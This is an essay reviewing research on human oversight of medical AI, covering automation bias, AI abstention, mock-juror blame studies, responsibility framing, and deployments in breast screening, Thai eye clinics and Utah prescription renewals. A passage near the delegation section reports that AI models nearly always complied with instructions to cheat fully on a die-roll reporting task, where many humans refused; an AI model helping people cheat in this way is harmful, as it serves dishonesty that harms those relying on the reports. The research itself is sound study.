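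When their own first answer was wrong, self-rated experts whose AI always advised accepted its correction less often as the session went on (57% of the time early on, 41% later). Among experts whose AI abstained, acceptance stayed about the same. Wolczynski and colleagues think that constantly weighing advice is tiring and that abstention gives confident people a rest. Experts in the abstention group did report less mental effort, but the researchers estimate that this accounts for only about 2 percentage points of the difference in acceptance between the groups, so most of it has some other cause.

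This result is mixed evidence that abstention will produce calibrated trust. Wolczynski and colleagues told the abstention group that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, but it abstained at random. The remaining advice was no better than before, so the experts had no good reason to follow it more. Following it more did no harm in the experiment because all the advice was sound. In a hospital where some wrong predictions get past the abstention mechanism, confident doctors might become more willing to follow those too.

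### When the AI is wrong and raises no flag

The heart-sound trial by Schlicker and colleagues had no mechanism for catching the AI's errors. The AI never abstained or indicated uncertainty as its accuracy fell from 90% to zero. All of its advice on the last ten recordings was wrong, and participants judged 58% of those recordings correctly. Each recording had only two possible answers, so they followed the wrong advice on the other 42%. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 37.5% of participants said it had become less reliable.

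A common proposal for preventing automation bias is to have people decide before they see the AI's answer. Schlicker and colleagues randomly assigned half of their participants to do this and expected them to catch more errors. In the last ten recordings, those who decided first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. With 24 people in each group, this is weak evidence that deciding first does harm, but it doesn't support the idea that deciding first helps.

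The AI's stated accuracy may explain part of the failure. Suppose a physician is right 80% of the time alone and believes the experimenters' statement that the AI is right 96% of the time. If their errors are independent, in 100 cases the AI will be right and the physician wrong about 19 times, and the reverse will happen about 3 times. A physician who disagrees with the AI should therefore expect it to be right about six times out of seven. Given what the physician has been told, changing a correct answer to match the AI's is not careless.

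The same physician should expect to disagree with the AI in about 22 cases out of 100, and in 80 once the AI is always wrong. People who had written down their own answers first were in the best position to notice this increase, but only a third of them reported a change in the AI's reliability when asked, compared with 42% of the other group. Many seem to have doubted themselves instead. Their confidence in their first answers fell during the experiment, although the accuracy of those answers did not.

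Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers may be better placed than busy doctors to spot a malfunction, because they can monitor many cases at once. A hospital could record each doctor's answer before showing the AI's, use a computer to count the disagreements, and investigate when they become more frequent than usual. Having doctors decide first would then be useful even if it didn't help them with the current patient.

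In the last ten recordings of the trial, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong. They therefore cannot tell how much of the final drop came from the mismatch rather than the bad advice. Nearly half of the participants had no professional experience, although experience made no difference to the results.

### The human as backstop

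Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards for successful oversight. People working with an AI should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than people alone. Their participants missed the first standard when the AI worked well, scoring 81% with an AI that was 90% accurate, and missed the second when it malfunctioned. Jabbour and colleagues' clinicians show a similar pattern. They scored 83% on the conditions for which they saw the AI's answer, where the AI scored 91%, and did somewhat worse than without AI on those for which the answer was withheld. In the wildlife experiment, people who saw only the deferral message met both standards, doing better than the AI, which was right on half of the images, and no worse than people without any message, who were right on 58.4%.

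Deferring a case to a person gives some protection, but developers can't assume that the person will perform as well as they did before the software was introduced. The size of the difference is uncertain and may depend on details such as whether other predictions stay on the screen. Developers would need to measure it with their own software and users, counting missed cases and false alarms separately.

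Written cases also leave out much of what a doctor does when unsure. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study had to choose whether to give each treatment, and took a median of about 20 minutes to complete the survey. On a ward they could have ordered another test, asked a colleague or waited a few hours. These options only help doctors who realise they are unsure. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people with AI advice suspend judgement less often, even when the advice is wrong. In one of its experiments, with 863 people, higher stakes made participants more willing to suspend judgement whether or not they had advice. Clinicians on a ward might therefore be more cautious than those in a survey, though they would also be more tired and more often interrupted.

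A written case also ends with the first decision, so a clinician in a survey who withholds antibiotics from a patient with pneumonia cannot correct the mistake later. In a hospital, the patient's fever may rise overnight and another doctor may start antibiotics in the morning. The harm from a missed treatment depends partly on how soon someone sees the patient again.

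## Experiments on blame and felt responsibility

A jury might blame Joan Pell's radiologist for the missed cancer, and a radiologist who fears blame may read the next image differently. Researchers study these two effects separately. In blame experiments, they describe a harmful decision to members of the public and ask whom they blame. They study how responsibility changes the work by telling decision-makers how responsible they are, or by limiting their choices, and then measuring what they do.

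### When the AI saw what the radiologist missed

In 2025 Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues asked 1,334 US adults to act as jurors in an invented malpractice case. About half read about a radiologist who missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. The others read about a radiologist who missed a cancer, which delayed the treatment of a patient who later died. Each juror saw one of five versions of the case and decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care, the legal duty to work with the ordinary skill of the profession. The table shows how many sided against the radiologist, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

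| Version of the case | Missed brain bleed | Missed cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too, and jurors knew that 1% of its "normal" results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it, and jurors knew that 50% of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% | 73.1% |

A correct flag from the AI raised the share siding against the radiologist by 17 percentage points in the first case and 14 in the second. When the AI had made the same mistake as the radiologist, the share fell by only 6 and 2 points, and these drops could be due to chance.

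Disclosing the AI's error rates helped the radiologist, especially in the brain-bleed case. If the AI's "normal" results are wrong only 1% of the time, a radiologist who reached the same conclusion looks more reasonable. If half of its flags are false alarms, a radiologist who ignores one looks less careless. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, Bernstein suggests that people tend to assume AI gets everything right, and sympathise more with a radiologist who contradicts it once they know it makes mistakes.

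The jurors' leniency about false alarms is hard to justify, though. If half of the flags are false, a patient with a flagged scan has an even chance of a brain bleed, and in this case a "no bleeding" report meant that the patient would get a blood thinner. A radiologist who knows this has much more reason to look again than one who has no AI. Yet jurors sided against the radiologist with AI 49% of the time and the one without it 56% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant. They may have taken the 50% as a reminder that machines make mistakes, without working out what it implied for this patient.

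### When the radiologist reads the scan twice

Bernstein's group used the brain-bleed case again in a 2026 experiment published in *Nature Health* and described in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. Each of 282 mock jurors read one of two versions. In both, the AI flagged the scan but the radiologist reported no bleeding. In the single-read version, the radiologist looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the double-read version, the radiologist looked at it before and after seeing the result.

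Of the 142 jurors who read about a single reading, 106 (75%) sided against the radiologist. Of the 140 who read about a double reading, 74 (53%) did. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) notes that 53% is close to the earlier figure for a radiologist with no AI. The extra reading seems to have removed the whole penalty for contradicting a correct AI, although the radiologist's mistake and the patient's brain damage were the same in both cases.

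The experiment does not show whether jurors were responding to the number of readings or to their order. The study's preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, raises the possibility that the protection comes from giving an interpretation before the AI's result. A third version with two readings, both after the AI's flag, would have separated these explanations. It also isn't known whether a double reading would help a radiologist when the AI misses the abnormality.

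A workflow that protects the radiologist in court, such as double reading, may do little for the patient. In Schlicker and colleagues' heart-sound trial, people who recorded their own judgement first were no better at resisting the AI's wrong advice. Hospitals might still adopt double reading to reduce their legal risk, and it would take up radiologists' time.

The penalty for contradicting AI also gives radiologists a reason to agree with it. Grayson Baird, who worked on both experiments, told Penn State that patients suffer as a result, undergoing unnecessary tests because a radiologist did not dare to dismiss a flag. In terms of Chow's rule, fear of a lawsuit leads the radiologist to give more weight to a miss when the AI has flagged the scan, even though the miss is no worse for the patient.

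The incentive also applies to treatment decisions. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians to judge a case in which chemotherapy harmed a patient with ovarian cancer. An AI had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the physician had accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether other careful doctors could have made the same decision.

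The Americans rated a physician who chose the standard dose 5.45 if the AI had recommended it and 5.03 if the AI had recommended the unusual dose. They rated a physician who chose the unusual dose 5.16 with the AI's support and 4.74 without it. The AI's support raised the rating by about 0.4 points whichever dose the patient received. The German physicians' ratings matter because German courts rely heavily on judge-appointed medical experts. These physicians also thought it less reasonable to reject the AI's advice to give the standard dose (5.31) than to accept it (6.03), so the preference for agreeing with AI is not just a mistake made by lay jurors.

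### What jurors might make of an abstention

The AI in these experiments always flagged the scan, cleared it or recommended a treatment. It never abstained, so the results don't apply directly to Pell's radiologist. If jurors treated an abstention as no advice, between 56% and 65% of them might side against the radiologist, about the same as for one without AI. If they took it as a warning that the software could not clear the image, the figure could approach the 73% to 79% for a radiologist who dismissed a flag. The patient's lawyer would presumably argue that the software had singled out this image, and the radiologist's lawyer that it had offered no help.

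Bernstein's design could test this with one more version of the case. Several wordings would be worth trying, because "the model defers to you" and "this image needs careful review" may lead to different verdicts after the same mistake.

*The Clinician's Veto* (2026) examined AI that writes prescriptions and can escalate them to a clinician for review. In two of its scenarios, the AI stated its confidence and escalated the case, and the clinician agreed with its choice. The clinician was held slightly more responsible when the AI had been unsure than when it had been confident, by an average of 0.16 points. In two other scenarios, the AI issued the prescription without escalating it or stating its confidence. The organisation behind the AI was held more responsible when the AI had been confident than when it had been unsure, by 0.29 points.

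An AI that reports uncertainty may therefore shift a little responsibility to the person who takes the case. But in these scenarios the AI still made a choice, which the clinician approved, so they did not test abstention. Clinicians in the study wanted the AI to abstain and show only the clinical data when its uncertainty came from gaps in its knowledge. If abstention causes the same shift, that design would leave them with more of the responsibility.

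### Whether people spread the blame

Bernstein's jurors could find against the radiologist but could not blame the software company or the hospital, so their verdicts cannot show whether AI spreads blame across the three. Other researchers have asked people to rate how much blame each of several parties deserves.

*Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) reports two studies of about 200 people each, using bail cases from Florida. Participants read about a defendant, a bail recommendation or decision made by either a human judge or an AI program, and whether the defendant later reoffended. The AI program was based on COMPAS, a risk-scoring tool that US courts use. Participants blamed the AI and the humans about equally, but thought the humans had more of the authority, skill and duty needed for the job. For both AI and humans, they agreed most strongly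 that whoever made the recommendation or decision should justify it.

In the study where the AI gave advice, a human judge always followed it, but participants rated only the adviser. The equal ratings therefore can't show whether blaming the AI reduced the blame on the judge.

In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision* (Liu and Li, 2026), 300 Chinese adults read about a legal decision that gave too little weight to mitigating information. They then rated how responsible the human reviewer and the AI each were, on a scale from 1 to 7.

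| What the AI and the reviewer did | Human's responsibility | AI's responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| AI found documents, human made the recommendation | 5.56 | 1.99 |
| AI made a recommendation, human could inspect and reject it | 4.44 | 3.22 |
| AI did most of the analysis, human mainly checked for procedural errors | 3.87 | 4.76 |

Those with more control received more blame, which is evidence against Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone. But the reviewer who mainly checked for procedural errors still received a good deal of blame. The three versions changed the AI's role, the human's authority and the chances to intervene together, so it is unclear which of these mattered.

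In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) found that working with an AI can increase a person's share of the blame. In four experiments with 1,801 people in total, a two-member team at a bank made a mistake, such as discriminating against loan applicants, and participants did not learn which member had caused it. Participants gave a human 7 to 14 points more responsibility, out of 100, when the other member was an AI than when it was another human. This held even when they had to imagine being the human who worked with the AI. The researchers attribute the effect to people's belief that an AI has less autonomy, but they did not register their predictions in advance.

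These two results are compatible if people blame whoever had control when they know who that was, and otherwise assume it was the human. Liu and Li told participants what the reviewer could inspect and change, while Nyilasy and colleagues deliberately left the cause unclear. After a missed cancer, a patient's family would probably know as little as Nyilasy and colleagues' participants did, unless the hospital could show who had set the cut-offs and what the radiologist had seen.

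Blame that people place on the AI itself also has to be reassigned to a person or company, because the law can't make software pay damages. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) asked 199 US mock jurors to consider harms involving generative AI, such as an AI that deleted a business's data. They divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person using it and the AI itself. Thirty-six percent gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. Nguyen and colleagues then told them that an AI cannot legally bear fault and asked them to divide it again.

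Three jurors who began with the same division show how differently people did this:

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, first division | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Juror A, second division | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Juror B, second division | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Juror C, second division | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Juror A moved the AI's whole share of the blame to the company. Juror B increased everyone else's share in proportion, and juror C shifted so much to the victim and the user that the company ended up with less than before. In 71 of the 97 divisions that had blamed the AI, some of its share went to the victim or the user. In 26 cases, they received more than a proportional increase would have given them. None of the scenarios involved a doctor, but in a hospital the user would be the radiologist.

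These experiments suggest that AI's effect on blame depends on what jurors are told and how the workflow is designed. Mock jurors will blame an AI alongside a human, but they shift much of that blame back to people once they learn that the AI can't bear it. When nobody explains who controlled what, they tend to blame the human. Having the radiologist read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result lowered verdicts against the radiologist by 22 points. The size of such effects in real trials is unknown, because participants worked alone and online, judging short descriptions without expert witnesses or deliberation.

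### Telling physicians who is responsible

*Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Liu and Wu, 2026) reports the most direct test of how responsibility affects medical decisions. Liu and Wu randomly assigned 105 licensed physicians to four groups and excluded nine who failed attention checks, which left 24 in each group. The physicians diagnosed ten written cases adapted from China's medical licensing examination, five easy and five difficult. For each case, they gave a diagnosis and a confidence rating, then saw the advice and reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5.2. If they disagreed with it, they could revise their answer.

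One group read that the physician was fully responsible, and another read that the physician and the AI's developers shared responsibility equally. A "dynamic" group received reminders about responsibility when they and the AI disagreed. The control group received no instructions about responsibility. The last column shows the gap between physicians' confidence and their accuracy, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

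| Group | Accuracy of final diagnoses | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.592 | 0.150 |
| Full responsibility | 0.596 | 0.193 |
| Equal sharing | 0.496 | 0.383 |
| Dynamic | 0.717 | 0.040 |

Telling physicians that they were fully responsible made almost no difference. If accountability improves decisions, as Parsons and Rodman argue, it should have helped, but physicians in the control group may have assumed they were fully responsible anyway. The result is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 9 percentage points to a gain of 10.

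Physicians who shared responsibility equally got about one more case in ten wrong than the control group, though this could be chance (p = .07). Their confidence was clearly less accurate than the control group's. The dynamic group got about one more case in ten right than the control group (confidence interval 4 to 21 points), which would be a large gain for an intervention of a few lines of text.

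Liu and Wu suggest that equal sharing may have led to diffusion of responsibility, but they did not measure how responsible anyone felt. Their other results don't fit that explanation well. Physicians in both the equal-sharing and dynamic groups took less personal credit for the diagnoses than the control group did and found the task less demanding. If sharing the work with an AI had simply made physicians careless, the dynamic group should have done worse too. Both groups also revised their diagnoses more often than the control group, at similar rates, so they must have differed in which diagnoses they changed.

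The dynamic group's advantage could come from the timing of the reminder rather than its message about responsibility. A message that appears just as a physician is about to overrule the AI, or give in to it, may work because it makes the physician stop and think. A neutral message, such as "Please check the patient's history again", might have worked just as well. Testing this would require one group that saw a neutral message at the same moment and another that saw the responsibility message at a different moment.

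Some details of the trial are also reasons for caution. Liu and Wu report simple randomisation, which would divide 96 people into four groups of exactly 24 only about once in 900 times. The survey platform may have filled each group to a quota, which would matter if physicians dropped out of some groups more than others. The dynamic group's confidence score also looks too good. Physicians in that group varied in accuracy, so if each had been exactly as confident as the group was accurate on average, the typical gap between a physician's confidence and accuracy would have been about 0.08, twice the reported figure. Either these physicians judged their own performance unusually well, or the score measures something other than the typical gap.

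Liu and Wu registered their plan before collecting data, but didn't enter the study in a clinical-trial registry until afterwards. The journal's editor judged the risk of bias to be low. A larger replication would be more informative than further analysis of 24 people per group, especially if it ran long enough to show whether physicians begin to ignore the reminders.

Even if the effect is real, a deferring AI could not trigger the reminder by disagreeing with the doctor, because it gives no answer. A hospital could attach the reminder to the deferral message instead. The radiologist would then see it before forming a view, whereas Liu and Wu's physicians had already committed to a diagnosis.

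### How much choice people need to feel responsible

Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) measured felt responsibility in *Don't blame me*. They asked 274 people to take over from an autonomous delivery drone in ten emergencies. The screen listed six possible actions, and an AI left six, four, two or one of them available, depending on the group. It removed the least suitable actions and always left the correct one. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash, and participants then rated how responsible they felt.

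Participants with only one available action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, who all felt about equally responsible. Participants could also reject every action, but did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, so being allowed to refuse apparently didn't feel like having a choice. Those with one action did not compensate by holding the drone's developer more responsible.

Abstention should preserve felt responsibility, because it removes the AI's advice but none of the doctor's options. But felt responsibility is a poor measure of how much control a person has. People felt no less responsible when the AI had ruled out four of their six possible actions. Faas and colleagues warn that designers could exploit this by leaving people a "pseudo-choice". A radiologist with sixty images to read might likewise feel fully responsible for each one, and accept the blame for a workload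 that somebody else set.

### Delegating without giving an explicit order

People who set up an automated system may also behave differently because a machine carries out their wishes. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied this with a game in which participants rolled a die ten times and earned more for reporting higher numbers. Some reported the results themselves, and others had a machine do it. The share who were honest depended on how they instructed the machine:

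| Who reported, and how | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| Participants themselves | about 95% |
| Machine, following a rule for each number | about 75% |
| Machine, trained on examples the participant chose | about 50% |
| Machine, given a goal between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

Köbis and colleagues think people cheat more when they can get a dishonest result without explicitly asking for it. The last figure may exaggerate this because participants chose a goal on a dial with seven settings, only one of which counted as honest, so someone choosing at random would have appeared honest just 14% of the time. But the pattern appeared in two studies, and it held when the researchers relabelled the dial and when they measured how much the reports overstated the rolls.

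A further experiment by Köbis and colleagues gives one reason to keep a person in the loop. Participants who wrote instructions in ordinary language did not ask machines to cheat significantly more than they asked humans. But when told to cheat fully, about half of the humans refused, even though they would have earned more by complying, while the AI models nearly always complied. The gap may be smaller now, because newer models have replaced GPT-4 and the others tested, and explicit prohibitions reduced the cheating.

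For deferral, these results apply more to the committee that sets the thresholds than to the radiologist who receives the image. A committee that asks for software to clear 60% of images unread is setting a goal, and its members never have to say how many missed cancers they will accept. This can make a harsh choice easier even for honest members. If they had to approve the lower cut-off together with the number of cancers it would probably miss each year, they would be closer to the participants who wrote a rule for each number, about three-quarters of whom were honest.

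## Observation of clinics where AI hands cases to people

People in an experiment know that no patient will suffer if they get a case wrong. In a clinic the patients are real, staff use the AI for months, and it makes mistakes at its usual rate. But researchers often cannot choose who uses the AI there, and they may need years to find out which decisions were wrong.

### Breast screening in Germany

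The largest of these studies, PRAIM, took place in Germany's national breast screening programme. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women aged 50 to 69 screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023.

In this programme, two radiologists independently read every woman's mammograms. If either finds something suspicious, both discuss it with a head radiologist at a consensus conference, which decides whether to recall her for more tests. PRAIM added software from the Berlin company Vara that scores each examination from 0 (least suspicious) to 1 (most suspicious). What a radiologist saw depended on the score:

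1. If the score was low, the examination had a "normal" tag in the radiologist's worklist. This applied to 57% of examinations.
2. If the score was very high, the radiologist first read the images without help. If they cleared the woman, a warning appeared with the suspicious area marked, and they could change their decision or keep it. About 1.5% of examinations had scores this high.
3. For the scores in between, about 42% of the total, the software showed no prediction.

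This is selective prediction, and every woman still had two human readers. A missing "normal" tag was also informative, because where radiologists used the software, about 1 in 64 women without the tag turned out to have cancer, compared with about 1 in 7,700 women with it. A radiologist who knows those two figures has much of the background knowledge that Joan Pell's radiologist lacked.

Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when at least one of the two readers used the software, and 5.7 when neither did. They recalled about the same number of women (37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000). Of the one extra cancer per 1,000, about 0.6 was ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts and may never become dangerous. Invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, but that increase could be due to chance. Some of the extra detections may therefore be overdiagnosis,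 and Eisemann and colleagues expect to need two to three years of follow-up to find out.

### How far the radiologists followed the software

The warnings show reliance most clearly. Radiologists saw 2,233 of them and accepted 1,077, or 48%. The accepted warnings led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues say these cancers would otherwise have been missed, although the second radiologist might have caught some of them.

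The radiologists rejected 1,156 of the software's warnings, so they did not simply accept whatever it showed them. Whether their trust was calibrated depends on how many of the women whose warnings they rejected later develop a cancer in the marked area. If ten do, the radiologists were very good at telling right warnings from wrong ones, but if 200 do, they lost half of the benefit. Eisemann and colleagues plan to follow these women up.

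*Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022), an earlier Vara study, simulated a similar workflow with old mammograms and assumed that radiologists would accept every "normal" tag and every warning. On that assumption, a radiologist with the software found 2.6 percentage points more of the cancers than one without it. In practice, radiologists rejected more than half of the warnings.

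They also overruled some of the tags, sending 8,032 examinations tagged normal in the group that used the software to a consensus conference. This led to 1,905 recalls, which found 20 cancers, or about 95 recalls for each cancer. The accepted warnings led to fewer than three recalls for each cancer found.

Radiologists found 20 cancers in examinations that the software had tagged normal, but they might have found more without the tag. The software also scored the examinations in the comparison group, where radiologists found 25 cancers among the 107,164 it rated normal. At that rate, the radiologists who used the software would have found about 36 cancers in their 154,891 examinations tagged normal, rather than 20. Automation bias would produce this pattern. However, the gap is on the border of what chance could explain, individual radiologists contributed to the two groups in different proportions,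 and some in the comparison group may have seen the tag in the worklist. The radiologists who used the software also recalled slightly more of the women tagged normal (1.2% against 1.1%), which is hard to reconcile with inattention.

Reading times are weaker evidence. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged normal, 30 seconds on those without a prediction and 99 seconds on the highly suspicious ones. Clearly normal images are quick to read anyway, so the 16 seconds may not reflect trust in the tag. The researchers could only time people who were using Vara's software, so they couldn't tell how long the same images would have taken without it. The 99 seconds suggest that radiologists did look again instead of dismissing the warning, although difficult images would have taken longer in any case.

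### Who set the thresholds

The two thresholds came from older German screening data and were set to meet workload targets of about 60% of examinations tagged as normal and about 1.5% triggering a warning. In the earlier simulation, Leibig and colleagues had looked for the pair of thresholds that found the most cancers without adding false alarms. Under that rule, no number of extra cancers found would justify one extra false alarm. Both papers explain the choice in terms of accuracy and workload, without considering how much worse a missed cancer is than an unnecessary recall.

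Vara funded the simulation, and its staff helped write both papers. This is normal for medical software, and a company is well placed to know what its product can do. A clinic that installs the software also accepts the company's judgement about misses and false alarms, unless someone at the clinic reviews it. During the study, Vara updated the software ten times and replaced the AI models three times, so a radiologist who had learned how far to trust one version was soon using another.

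### What voluntary use did to the comparison

Radiologists decided for each examination whether to use Vara's software or their usual viewer. Many read the examinations tagged normal in Vara's viewer, which could present them one after another, then switched to their usual viewer for the rest. The usual viewers had a zoom function that Vara's at first lacked, and it was easier to compare notes at a consensus conference if everyone had used the same viewer.

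An invented example shows how badly this can distort a comparison. Suppose 10,000 examinations are tagged normal and include 1 cancer, while another 10,000 are untagged and include 120. Radiologists find every cancer with or without the software, but they use it for 80% of the tagged examinations and 40% of the untagged ones. They then find about 4 cancers per 1,000 examinations read with the software and 9 per 1,000 read without it. The software appears to cut the detection rate by about half, although it has no effect on detection.

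The sorting in PRAIM was milder than this, but it still forced Eisemann and colleagues to abandon their original analysis. They instead estimated how likely each pair of radiologists was to use the software for examinations with and without the tag, and gave the most weight to examinations that were about as likely to be read with the software as without it. Before this adjustment, the group with AI support had 6.4 cancers per 1,000 and the other group 6.0. The recall rate in the AI group was 16% higher before the adjustment and 2.5% lower after it.

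The researchers checked the method by applying it to a placebo, and it correctly showed almost no effect. The method cannot correct for unrecorded differences, for example if radiologists used the software more on busy afternoons.

Voluntary use is an imperfect measure of trust, since some of the radiologists who declined the AI did so because they wanted a better zoom.

### Sweden and Spain

The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI support, so radiologists could not choose who received it. In the AI group, software scored each examination from 1 to 10. Examinations scoring 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those scoring 10 went to two, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. Lund University says the AI also marked suspicious areas on the images. Earlier results, summarised by ecancer,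 showed that radiologists using AI support had 44% less reading to do and found 29% more cancers.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, reported the trial's final results in January 2026. It compared rates of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. This is the 12% cut in AusDoc's headline, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial showed that AI-supported screening was not appreciably worse on this measure, but did not show whether it was better.

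The evidence on sensitivity is stronger. Screening with AI support caught 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and produced no more false alarms. The improvement held for invasive cancers but not for cancers in situ, which slightly eases the concern about overdiagnosis in PRAIM. The trial cannot separate the effect of sending most images to a single radiologist from the effect of marking suspicious areas for that radiologist, and the marks may account for most of the improvement.

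A Spanish trial, led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues in Córdoba according to AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, tested a strategy in which nobody reads the low-risk examinations. According to the abstract, reproduced by the Institut national du cancer (2026), the strategy reduced radiologists' workload by 63.6%. It found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 6.3, but recalled 14.8% more women, and so failed the trial's test for recalls. The extra recalls came from ordinary digital mammography. With tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional image, recalls and detection both stayed about the same.

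| | PRAIM (Germany) | MASAI (Sweden) | Córdoba (Spain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 461,818 | 105,934 | 31,301 |
| Who reads a low-risk examination | Two radiologists | One radiologist | Nobody |
| How researchers compared | Radiologists chose when to use AI | Women randomly assigned | Each examination assessed both ways |
| Radiologists' workload | Same number of readings | 44% lower | 63.6% lower |
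| Cancers found | 6.7 vs 5.7 per 1,000 | 29% more | 7.3 vs 6.3 per 1,000 |
| False alarms | About the same | About the same | 14.8% more recalls |

The "nobody" in the last column needs a qualification. ScreenPoint Medical, which makes the software, reports in *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* that every examination in the Spanish trial also went through the standard two human readings. The comparison of accuracy is very clean because both strategies were tested on the same women. But no woman in the trial depended on the AI alone, so we can't learn from it whether women would keep coming to a service in which nobody looks at most of the images, or who would have to explain a cancer in an image nobody had looked at.

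The German data allow a rough estimate of how much reading time it takes to find a cancer among low-risk images. Examinations tagged normal took an average of 39 seconds to read, so one radiologist reading all 154,891 of them would need about 1,680 hours, or 84 hours for each of the 20 cancers found. This excludes the time for second readings and recalls. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read any of these examinations, the group with AI support would still have had a detection rate 16.7% higher than the comparison group, and 15% fewer recalls. A health service short of radiologists might well decide that the 84 hours would save more lives elsewhere, but it would then miss cancers like these 20 at screening.

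### Eye clinics in Thailand

In Thailand, software that screened for eye disease deferred far more often than clinics could handle. Emma Beede and colleagues at Google observed 11 clinics and interviewed their nurses for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2020). Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can cause blindness. The nurses had been photographing patients' eyes and sending the images to a specialist, whose answer could take up to ten weeks. Google's system could assess an image within minutes.

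To avoid mistakes, the system rejected images that were too dark or blurred. It rejected 393 of the first 1,838 images (21%), partly because many clinics had no room that staff could darken properly. Under the study's rules, a patient with a rejected image had to see an eye specialist, often at a distant hospital on another day. Nurses spent time retaking photographs and were frustrated when a rejected image looked healthy to them. Slow internet connections also caused queues. Some nurses discouraged patients from joining the study because they feared the patients would make a pointless journey.

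The quality threshold succeeded in terms of accuracy, because an image the system never grades cannot count as a wrong answer. The burden fell on the nurses and on patients who might lose a day's pay, none of whom had chosen the threshold. The nurses who steered patients away objected to what happened when the system made no diagnosis, and they may still have trusted the diagnoses it did make.

Google's team responded by having an eye specialist review each rejected image with the patient's records. The patient travelled only if the specialist thought it necessary. This made deferral much less of a burden on patients without changing the software or its threshold.

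Later research concentrated on accuracy. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme* (Ruamviboonsuk et al., 2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites. The system identified 91% of the patients whose sight was at risk, compared with 85% for the specialists who checked its work. In 2024 Google licensed the software to companies in Thailand and India, which aim to provide six million screenings over ten years. At the original rejection rate, the AI would give no result for more than a million of those screenings, so how clinics handle rejected images will matter about as much as the diagnoses.

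### AI prescribing in Utah

In Utah, an AI system renews existing prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, with physicians checking fewer of them as the pilot proceeds. The state temporarily suspends some of its licensing rules so that companies can test such systems. Its first medical pilot, with the company Doctronic, went live in January 2026. The AI checks the patient's identity and prescription, asks about side effects, allergies and other medicines, and then either recommends a renewal or escalates the case to a physician. It may not start a new drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances.

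The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which both sides signed in October 2025, divides the pilot into three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a physician reviews each renewal afterwards. After that, physicians review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. The state later tightened the rule, and each group of drugs must now reach 250 reviewed prescriptions before moving to the second phase.

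In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter calling for the pilot's immediate suspension and complaining that nobody had consulted the board. The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that the pilot was safe because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That reply addresses only the first phase, but the board's letter concerned AI renewing prescriptions without a physician's authorisation, which the later phases allow.

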